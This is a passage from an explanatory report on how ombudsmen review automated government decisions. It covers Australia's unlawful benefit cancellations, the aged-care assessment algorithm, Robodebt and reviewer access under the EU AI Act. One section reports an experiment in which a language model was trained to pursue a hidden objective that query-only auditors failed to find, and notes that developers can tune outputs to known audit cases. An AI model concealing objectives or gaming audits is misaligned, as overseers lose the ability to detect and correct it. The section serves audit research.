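The Targeted Compliance Framework is a system of penalties for people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, job searches or other tasks required for payment. It began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, applies the heavier penalties, and private employment providers set most of the tasks and record demerits. Someone who collects five demerits, and whom Services Australia judges capable of meeting the requirements, enters the "penalty zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third costs four weeks' payment, and the person has to apply again.

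The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how Services Australia cancelled payments. An officer decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If there was none, the officer recorded the failure, and the software cancelled the payment immediately. At first this matched the law, which said that the government "must" impose the penalty.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officers now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to each person's failure. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment for no good reason but turn up that afternoon, and taking away four weeks' income would be hard to justify. But the agencies changed neither the software nor the procedure, and the officers never considered whether cancellation was right. A human took a real part in each case, in the sense used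 in the previous section, but not in the decision the amendment had added.

The software cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. (The figure sometimes appears as 9,642 because the report prints the mark for footnote 2 directly after 964.) Another 45 people lost payments automatically after DEWR's head, the Secretary, had ordered a pause. Those cancellations fell under a separate provision, for people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks. DEWR didn't pause cancellations under that provision until 24 September 2024.

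### How everyone missed it

DEWR had drafted the amendment itself. It told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice better, so nobody had planned to change the process. The policy team knew the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed the lawyers knew too, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would require.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021, while the bill was in draft, it asked DEWR to explain the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later. DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the matter again. The government introduced the bill a month later. The change was one small part of a large bill on a tight timetable.

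The quality checks couldn't make up for this because the people running them made the same assumption. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, but nobody had updated those rules for the new law. Services Australia checked whether legislation and policy supported its officers' decisions, but assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Its team for investigating cases of serious harm to customers looked for signs of poor administration, and these cancellations followed the normal procedure. The Ombudsman advises agencies to begin testing with the legislation itself and to repeat the tests whenever they modify the system. Even that might have failed here, since nobody modified the system when the law changed, so agencies also need to repeat the tests whenever the law changes.

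DEWR's staff did find several coding faults in the same software. The first two had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. An agency can discover faults like these more easily than the unlawful cancellations, because they make the software depart from rules that its staff know, while the cancellations followed the business rules exactly.

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023, about 17 months after the law had changed. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. If the cancellations came at an even rate, more than a third happened in those last ten months. The Ombudsman accepted that the legal position was unclear in September 2023, but thought that DEWR should have acted once it had the draft advice, and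 that by continuing it had passed the legal risk on to people living below the poverty line.

### The investigation and its recommendations

The case shows that a complaint, a referral and an own-motion start can overlap. DEWR officials briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, and the Secretary followed on 4 December. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, complained. The Ombudsman announced the investigation on 4 February 2025, and ACOSS (2025) described it as a response to its complaint. In the chronology, the Ombudsman gives the department some of the credit, although DEWR had waited almost five months after the pause before it said anything. The office conducted an own-motion investigation, so it could examine every cancellation and the drafting of the law as well as the matters in the complaint.

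It published the report on 6 August 2025. The Ombudsman's opinion was that the agencies had acted contrary to law, and seven recommendations followed.

| Recommendation | Problem behind it |
|---|---|
| Don't resume the cancellations until they comply with the law | Nobody exercised the discretion that the law required |
| Issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards required by the 2022 Act | It was still missing after more than three years |
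| Give staff a short guide to who must check automated systems when a law changes | Policy staff and lawyers relied on each other |
| Train decision-makers in administrative law every year | Officers didn't consider whether to cancel |
| Check continuously that the framework follows law and policy | Quality checks missed the fault |
| Plan how to measure errors and compensate people, possibly all at once | Errors in automated systems can affect many people immediately |
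| Correct harmful faults quickly and tell the Ombudsman promptly | DEWR was slow to do either |

In its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted all the recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. Accepting the recommendations on cancellations required little change because DEWR had already paused them, and training or a short guide may not prevent another mistake. The recommendation to keep checking the system against the law is more substantial, provided that someone outside the team that wrote the rules does the checking.

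The main finding is well supported. The Ombudsman had the old and new wording of the law, and both agencies admitted they had changed nothing in response, so nobody needed to run the software to establish the fault. The number of people affected came from DEWR's own records. The same method would be much less likely to reveal a coding fault. The consultancy Deloitte completed a separate technical review in June 2025, in which it found the system unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

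### Who had lost money, and who got it back

The Commonwealth Ombudsman split the investigation in two because the framework was complex. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examines whether the decisions before the cancellations were fair and whether the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had put things right. It counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46% of this group, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

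A complaints-based system would probably miss these people. The investigators also observed interviews at Services Australia and found that the result depended most on how well people could argue their case and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their circumstances. The providers' records contained little useful background. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet the requirements rested on information the person had only just disclosed. Someone who found it hard to talk about domestic violence or an addiction might therefore have entered the penalty zone when a more forthcoming person would not have.

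By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80, about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of the basic payment. DEWR compensated people only if it concluded that an officer using the discretion properly would have let them keep their payments. This has some logic, because the compensation scheme covers actual loss and a lawful decision might have left some people no better off. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the agencies had cancelled all of these payments unlawfully, whatever they might otherwise have decided, and that people had immediately lost the money they lived on.

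The procedure also put most of the work on the people affected by the error. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a further claim, with evidence that might be three years old. DEWR's first letter didn't say when or why the unlawful cancellation had happened. The Ombudsman found this approach to compensation neither fair nor reasonable. In February 2025, six months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning someone that the next failure might lead to cancellation.

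The December report's eight recommendations include inviting people to describe all their losses before DEWR decides on compensation, giving clear written reasons for penalties, and ideally allowing people five days to respond before the software suspends a payment. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. The government then announced A$44 million for the framework. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that much of this money will pay for human decision-makers.

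The investigation may have covered only a small part of the problem. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under the provision applied to the other 45 people, and cited an analysis in *The Guardian* that put the number of illegal cancellations above 300,000. The Ombudsman didn't verify that figure, but said the agencies should apply the recommendations to those cases too.

### How the aged-care assessment works

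Since November 2025, Australia has used software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people receive under its Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into a digital questionnaire. One algorithm uses the answers to set a level of funding, and another decides how urgently the person needs help, which affects how long they wait for a place. The questionnaire combines 11 established tests of physical, mental and social needs, according to an expert commentary in the Hindustan Times, *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. There are eight levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A result one level too low can cost someone between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

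ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, from Australia's national audit office, describes the algorithm that sets funding as rules-based. Someone still had to decide which answers should lead to which funding level. According to the commentary, the best method would have been to assess many people, observe what care they needed, and check whether that care led to good results. Instead, experts estimated how much support people with particular answers would need. The department later used data from past assessments when it revised the rules. A reviewer may therefore need to ask which cases whoever wrote the rules had in mind and whether those cases were typical.

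Assessors had expected to be able to override a result. According to HelloCare (2026), an Australian aged care website, officials had told them they could use their clinical judgement, but the override function disappeared when the programme began. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had worked on the tool's design, said she felt "fury". The omission was deliberate. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an internal email headed "Dot points on override", which an official marked as highly important and sent about two weeks before the launch.

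The assessor therefore influences the input data but not the result. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the Ombudsman's findings, adds that assessors still prepare a support plan and approve some services, within limits set by the software. The account also describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease. Despite her extensive needs, the software put her in a priority category with a wait of ten to eleven months.

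### What the appeals can and cannot show

People can ask the department to review a result. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, cites officials who told a Senate hearing that people made 989 requests in the first five months. They made 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year under the previous system, so the monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. This is good evidence that something had gone wrong, though some of the increase could reflect publicity or a larger number of assessments.

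In 2026, after the Ombudsman began investigating, Aged Care Guide published the outcomes of 541 requests for review. The department had confirmed 92 results, changed or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. People had withdrawn the other 215. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the results they decided, but only 24% of all the cases listed. Neither percentage measures the software's error rate. People with a plainly wrong result are more likely to appeal, which would make the tool look worse than it is, but some people with a wrong result will be too ill to appeal, and the figures don't show why so many withdrew.

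### What the Ombudsman examined

The Ombudsman's investigation became public in mid-April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it, but others thought it too narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office was examining complaints but not directly investigating the algorithm. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned that such an inquiry might miss the central issue.

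The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 goes well beyond individual complaints to cover the law, the department's public explanations and its supervision of assessors. But according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. To do that, independent clinicians would have had to assess a random sample of people without seeing the software's results, and then compare their assessments with those results. An ombudsman could commission such a study, but it would take clinical expertise that the office doesn't normally need.

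The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, nevertheless concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate. The public explanations didn't show how particular answers led to a particular level of funding. He also found that the department had failed to carry out two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme that wrongly claimed debts from people on benefits. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as saying that officials had failed to grasp important parts of the law they had drawn up, and perhaps still failed to. The investigation didn't measure how many results were inappropriate. The article's statement that many were may well reflect the view of the people who complained.

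The input data also had problems. Outside organisations carry out the assessments under contracts worth A$1.5 billion. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises *The Guardian*'s coverage, reports that the department had not enforced the quality checks in those contracts or made sure all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Even a perfect formula will give a wrong result if an assessor misjudges how far a person can walk or how much they forget. An override wouldn't reliably correct this, because the same assessor would often decide whether to use it.

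On 6 October, three weeks before the report appeared, the department published information about the algorithm that sets the funding. Anderson welcomed this but said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. If they can, families will be able to check whether the software applied its rules correctly, but they still won't know whether those rules give people the care they need.

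### The department's defence

The department argued that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because two people with the same needs should receive the same help, whichever assessor visits them. If assessors can change results, families who know how to argue their case may get more than those who don't, much as the Ombudsman had found with unemployed people at Services Australia. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the reform by saying that the old system had misallocated A$4 billion.

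But treating people consistently is fair only if the questions capture what matters about their needs. If the formula underestimates the needs of people with a disease that advances quickly, applying it consistently will harm more of them. Letting assessors override the software with written reasons would partly address both concerns. The department could compare how often different assessors used the override to detect favouritism, and look for types of case in which many assessors disagreed with the software to find faults in the rules.

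The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm, as evidence that the tool worked. The opposition said that the tool had gone into use without a trial. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations had taken place but concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, which explains much of this disagreement. They may have shown that the questions were workable, but they couldn't show that the final rules gave good results or how the system would perform when nobody could correct it.

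### Recommendations and replies

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the people responsible for assessments could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for an independent review of the system and its rules, clearer information about how to appeal, and stronger audits. Social Mag adds that he criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. Although complaints are skewed, they can show investigators where to look first.

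The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides, which commits it to nothing. According to EconoTimes, it described a procedure for referring complex cases to the department, which the government had announced earlier in the year, as an alternative. An assessor who refers a case still has to persuade someone else to act, while an override would let the assessor correct the result directly. Anderson doubted that the referral procedure was enough. On 16 October the government had also announced a new form of review for exceptional circumstances, expected to start in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority is due to report in the first half of 2027.

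Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the Senate had already backed a bill from the conservative Coalition, the Greens and an independent senator to restore the override. The industry body Ageing Australia said it had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed it underestimated someone's needs or priority, but apparently not lower a result that was too generous. Allowing only upward changes protects older people from an assessor under pressure to save money, but it would also increase spending, or lengthen the queue if the budget stayed the same.

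In November a Senate committee joined the call for an override. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee used its interim report to demand immediate changes to the law and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and higher costs. The Ombudsman's investigation hadn't tested this claim about the tool's effects. The case for letting assessors correct obvious mistakes doesn't depend on it, but deciding to replace the algorithm would require evidence of how often it is wrong and in which direction.

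## What reviewers need access to

The access a reviewer needs depends on the kind of system and the suspected fault. The law and the agencies' own admissions were enough to show that the cancellations of unemployment benefits were unlawful, but measuring how often the aged-care tool is wrong would take new clinical assessments.

| Access to | What the reviewer can establish | What remains hidden |
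|---|---|---|
| Documentation, such as manuals, contracts and test reports | What the system is for, who approved it and how its makers say they tested it | Whether it works that way in practice |
| The person's input data | Wrong, outdated or missing facts about that person | What the system did with those facts |
| The decision log | What the system received, which version ran, what it returned and what staff did next | Why those inputs led to that result |
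| Test cases on the running system | How the result changes when one fact changes | Faults that none of the chosen cases triggers, and the causes of those that appear |
| The rules or the model itself | In a rule-based system, every condition, including rare ones; in a simple learned model, how much each input counts | Whether the rules follow the law; where a model's patterns came from |
| Training data with labels (learned models only) | Which people are missing from the examples, and whether the labels are accurate | How staff use the results |
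| Staff, and the legal advice behind the system | What officials knew, assumed or ignored | Whether the result was right for a particular person |

In the Finnish credit case, the applicant's own data would have shown a clean payment record, but not why the lender refused him. Test cases that changed only his gender or mother tongue would have revealed the discrimination. To learn where the points came from, the ombudsman needed the scoring service's figures on defaults in each population group.

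### Records that someone has to plan for

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe reviewability as a quality that an organisation has to design into a system. A decision process is reviewable if the organisation keeps the records that someone else would need to assess it, from the first proposal to the effects on people. They write mainly about learned models but think the idea applies to other software too.

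The idea comes from English administrative law. Judges reviewing an official's decision usually ask whether the official reached it properly, rather than judging its merits. For example, the official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check much of this for a learned model without understanding its mathematics, by examining the factors its makers selected, the training data, the data the system received about the person, and its output.

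The records cover four stages, which Cobbe and colleagues call commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Commissioning records show why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it considered and what its contract with the supplier requires. Model-building records cover where the data came from, how the developers filled gaps in it, and what they measured in place of things they couldn't measure. A university that can't measure a future student's success might use school grades instead, and a reviewer needs to know about that choice. Records from the last two stages cover individual decisions, their effects and any earlier audits.

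Organisations often lack the records reviewers need because nobody realised they would matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". This is probably more common than deliberate concealment, and an ombudsman's legal powers don't help with it, because there is no record to hand over.

No one can reliably reconstruct the record of a decision afterwards. Suppose a lender rejects someone in March and she complains in October. By then she has moved house, the lender has raised its minimum score and the supplier has retrained the model. With a rule-based system, the lender may still have the March rules in an archive, but it will also need the data the system held about her in March. With a learned model, even retraining on the same examples may produce a slightly different model, because many training procedures involve chance. If the software didn't record what the loan officer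 saw on the screen, the only evidence of it is the officer's memory of one case among hundreds.

A minimum record for one decision would contain:

- a case number, with the date and time
- the input data exactly as the system received it, and the source of each item
- the version of the rules or model, with any thresholds or weights the organisation had set
- the result, including the score behind a yes or no, and any error or warning
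- what the screen showed to staff, who handled the case, what they did, and their reasons for any override
- what the organisation told the person, and where else it sent the result
- any later correction.

Cobbe and colleagues mention most of these items but don't prescribe a fixed list, because a court, a regulator and a manager need different things. For a learned model, the organisation must also keep a copy of each version and the data used to train it. It has to do this only once per version, which limits the work.

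Cobbe and colleagues insist that the log must record what actually happened, since daily practice often differs from the manual. The ICO gives the example of managers who barely looked at applications rated red. A useful log would show whether the manager opened the application and for how long. A box that the software ticks automatically to confirm human review would be worse than no record, because it would mislead the reviewer.

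*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* presents a framework but does not test it on a working system. It acknowledges that others still have to work out what to log in each setting. But the argument for deciding what to log before launch doesn't depend on those details.

### Is it enough to test a system from outside?

A reviewer without logs or training data can still test a running system by giving it invented cases and examining its outputs. Auditors call this black-box access. Most voluntary outside audits of the leading AI models relied on it in 2024, when Casper, Ezell and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The paper argues for white-box access as well, which lets an auditor examine and alter a model's inner workings. It also argues for outside-the-box access, their term for access to the code, documentation, training data, details of how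 people use the system and the developer's own test results.

Their main argument is that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible combinations of answers, and 1,000 test cases would cover less than a tenth of one per cent of them. The auditor therefore has to guess where the faults are, and finding none is weak evidence that there are none. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

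Black-box tests can also mislead an auditor about causes. According to Casper and colleagues, techniques that change an input and watch the output often fail to identify which input caused a decision. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its results in a biased way. The auditor can't separate a model from the filters around it, so a filter may hide the model's faults.

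Much of their evidence concerns large neural networks that process images or text, and some of it matters little for ordinary decisions about loans or benefits. A reviewer could probably work out all of a four-input points system from outside. The argument for access to documents and data applies more widely, because no number of submitted cases will show a reviewer that the training examples left out half the population, or that the developers knew about a fault and launched anyway.

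*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Testing a system gives direct evidence about it, while a document gives only somebody's description. Black-box access works on any kind of system and carries less risk of a leak than stronger forms of access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, because a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more.

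An experiment at the AI company Anthropic supports giving reviewers more access. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the researchers deliberately made the objective hard to find. An ombudsman looking into a credit score will usually face an easier task, but may have less expertise.

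For most complaints, it makes sense to start with the log and a few test cases. If these don't explain the result, the ombudsman can ask for the rules, model or training data. The ombudsman's opinion should state what access the office had, because a finding of no discrimination is much weaker if the office ran 50 test cases than if it examined the training data.

### Access rights in the EU AI Act

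The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes several kinds of access a legal right, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Much rule-based software falls outside the Act because recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A simple benefit formula or a lender's age limit would therefore probably not be subject to any of the duties described here. The boundary is unclear, though, because a list of AI types in the 2026 amendments includes expert systems, which typically apply rules taken from human specialists.

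Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the purposes of these logs as identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after the system goes on the market, and helping the organisation using it monitor its operation. These purposes do not include reconstructing one person's case. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, for which the article requires a record of the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A similar list for loans and job applications would have helped ombudsmen considerably.

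Articles 19 and 26 of the original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for the purposes of review. The Finnish ombudsman investigated for more than a year, and nobody noticed the unlawful benefit cancellations in Australia for about 17 months. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence in both cases before a reviewer asked for it. Any complaint should therefore stop the deletion of the complainant's record, and an own-motion investigation should stop it for everyone affected.

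The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the strongest rights to market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce the Act. Providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as their tasks require it, including remote access where appropriate. They can obtain source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks of the data and documents have proved insufficient. Leaving source code until last suits learned models, because their code reveals little about why they favour one applicant over another, but it would work badly for rule-based systems, where the code contains the decision rules.

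An ombudsman's rights under Article 77 are weaker. The article covers public bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* gives the wording from before and after the 2026 amendment. Originally, such a body could request the documentation itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it must ask that authority, which obtains the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The authority must act "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline. If the documents are insufficient, the body can also ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The body keeps any power it already has under other laws to approach a company directly.

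Not every ombudsman will qualify. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, Austrian government guidance that predates the amendment, says a body needs supervisory or enforcement powers in the area of fundamental rights under national law. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman appears to have them. A general ombudsman who can only make recommendations might not qualify, and an employee who reviews decisions for a company would not.

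The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also moved some of the dates.

| Provision | Duty or right | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs | The same two dates |
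| Article 74 | Regulators can obtain documentation, datasets and, in some cases, source code | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 77 | Bodies protecting fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the regulator | 2 August 2026 |

Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged, so Articles 74 and 77 have applied since August 2026. However, they can have little effect yet. The provisions that define a high-risk system are among those postponed to December 2027, so a regulator probably can't use Article 74 to demand a recruitment tool's training data before then. Article 77 gives access to documents made under the Act, and most organisations don't yet have to make them.

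Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems without such changes therefore appear to be exempt from both the access rights and the logging duties. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but no such deadline applies to a private employer that keeps using an old scoring tool. For the next few years, an ombudsman in the EU will depend mostly on national law and on what organisations agreed to in their contracts.

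### Trade secrets and outside suppliers

Companies often object that access would expose their trade secrets. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which a public body could not, or would not, explain a decision it had made using software that calculated rental subsidies. The applicant could not find out how the software calculated them, because an outside company had supplied it and intellectual property law protected it.

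Trade secrecy is a fair reason not to publish a formula, but a weak reason to withhold it from a reviewer who must keep it confidential. In its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. Articles 74 and 77 of the EU's AI Act also bind those who receive documents to confidentiality.

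An ombudsman with no power over a supplier has to rely on the supplier's contract with the organisation. Cobbe and colleagues recommend terms that let the buyer audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. The contract should also require the supplier to keep old versions of its system and to answer an ombudsman's questions as well as the buyer's. A public body that can't get such terms should think hard about whether to buy the product, because it will still have to defend the decisions.

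Even when the reviewer sees everything, secrecy still prevents other experts from checking the reviewer's work, and the person who complained has to take the opinion largely on trust. How much an ombudsman may see and how much they may publish are separate questions.

### Privacy

A learned model's training data may describe thousands of people who never complained and never agreed to let an ombudsman read about their debts or illnesses. The decision logs are sensitive too. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could harm people and that police or surveillance agencies might want the logs.

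The reviewer usually doesn't need names. The organisation can replace them with codes, or the reviewer can specify the counts and watch the organisation's staff produce them. For logs, Cobbe and colleagues recommend encryption, limits on access and a record of everyone who opens them. These measures leave some risk, but refusing access also harms privacy, because people can't find out what an organisation has inferred about them.

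A reviewer can't measure whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group without some information about ethnicity. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use data on ethnicity, health and other protected characteristics to detect and correct bias, if no other data will do. But they may not pass the data to other parties, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These limits protect people from having their sensitive data reused, but a reviewer who arrives a year later may find only the provider's own account of the bias test. The provider should therefore at least record how it ran the test, on how many people, and with what results for each group.

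### Size

Cobbe and colleagues agree that recording everything is often impractical, because it needs vast storage and gives the reviewer too much to search. An organisation can even hide a fault by handing over a million pages. The minimum record is much smaller. If each decision took 20 kilobytes, a million decisions would take 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A reviewer can search and sample a million records, even though nobody could read them all. This works less well for the training data of a large language model, which may include a substantial part of the public internet. A reviewer can only search that data for particular material and rely on the developer's documentation for the rest.

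### Security and supervised access

A stolen credit model could help applicants manipulate their scores, and a leaked advanced AI model could help criminals. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to give auditors deep access while the company keeps control of the system.

One option is a remote connection through which the auditor can run tests on the model's inner workings but cannot copy the model. The company might also give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing the tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Remote access is convenient, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that engineers haven't yet worked out how to make it both flexible and secure. Because some requests could allow an auditor to reconstruct the model, Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure that lets the company object to a particular request and has someone else decide.

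Another option is supervised access on site. The reviewer works in a secure room at the company, on a computer that holds the model and the data but has no outside connection. The reviewer chooses which records to open and which tests to run, and takes away notes and totals instead of the data. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, inspects nuclear facilities on site. For a lender's scoring model, a week or two in a room at the lender's office would often be enough. The company may reasonably check that the reviewer's notes contain no customer names or source code, but it should not be able to remove a finding.

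The remaining protection is legal. Financial auditors sign contracts that forbid them to disclose the confidential accounts they see, and in the United States they must also follow conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues argue that similar duties could reduce the risk from someone auditing AI systems to about the same level as the risk from the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. That seems plausible for professionals who could lose their licence, though Casper and colleagues concede that companies may find it harder to secure the loyalty of outside auditors without new laws.

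The EU has given inspection powers of this kind to its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the AI Act. According to the amendments on EUR-Lex, its officials can enter business premises, examine and copy data, question staff and seal records. They can also order a company to retain documents, and the office can fine it for misleading answers. The powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines; they don't cover most benefit and credit systems.

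### What officials withheld over Robodebt

Robodebt was a rule-based system, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not need a model or training data to review it. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and treated any mismatch with the income the person had reported as a possible debt. The main legal question was whether the government could use an average to prove a debt. The government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

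The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office began an own-motion investigation into the Robodebt scheme on 10 January 2017, after a large number of complaints. The office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) states that the office used its legal powers to ask the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, for relevant documents, including legal advice. The department withheld some of them. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) describes the withheld documents as warnings that the scheme might be illegal.

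The reply to the Ombudsman's first request left out 2014 advice by lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated the omission. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at the department, intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the Ombudsman. She had left the advice out of the first reply and knowingly made misleading statements in the reply to the office's second request.

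The Ombudsman's 2017 report criticised several aspects of the scheme but did not call the averaging unlawful. The missing advice explains only part of this. The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt* reports that Louise Macleod, then a senior assistant ombudsman, told the Royal Commission her team had worried about averaging during the investigation. She could not persuade Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, to include those concerns. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) adds that the final version omitted questions the draft had raised about the scheme's legality. Glenn had doubted the advice he did receive, and told the commission he should have referred the department to a tribunal.

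The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) criticised the departments, finding dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office, finding that Glenn should have seen the reasons to doubt the scheme's lawfulness, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The commission found that he had failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by neither commissioning nor recommending outside legal advice. It concluded that the report's omissions and lack of clarity had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

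The criticism of the office seems fair. The legislation was public and the averaging rule was simple, so an independent lawyer could have compared them without any internal documents. The 2014 advice would also have proved that officials had known about the problem, and would have made Macleod's concerns much harder to leave out. An ombudsman investigating a rule-based system should therefore obtain independent legal advice as well as the agency's. It would also help to ask the agency for a list of all the legal advice it has received, including drafts, and to have a named official confirm in writing that the list is complete. The ombudsman could then interview the lawyers who gave the advice.

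Even then, an official may lie. The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson's conduct towards the Ombudsman was corrupt, but it did not refer her for prosecution. Canberra Daily reports that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions made during the commission's investigation.

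## Checking a decision against the data about the person

A reviewer who has the records can check whether a single decision was right and, if not, find where it went wrong. The same procedure works for rule-based systems and learned models, though written rules are easier to check.

1. Establish the date of the decision and the version of the system that made it. If a benefit office raised its rates in July but its software still used the June rates in August, nothing in the applicant's own file will show the mistake.
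2. Recover the input data exactly as the system received it. The person's file may look different now, because somebody has updated it or because one database failed to pass a field to another.
3. Compare each item with its source, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter. This exposes wrong data.
4. Run the case again on the same version. With a rule-based system, also work out the result by hand from the written rules. If the two results differ, the code is wrong.
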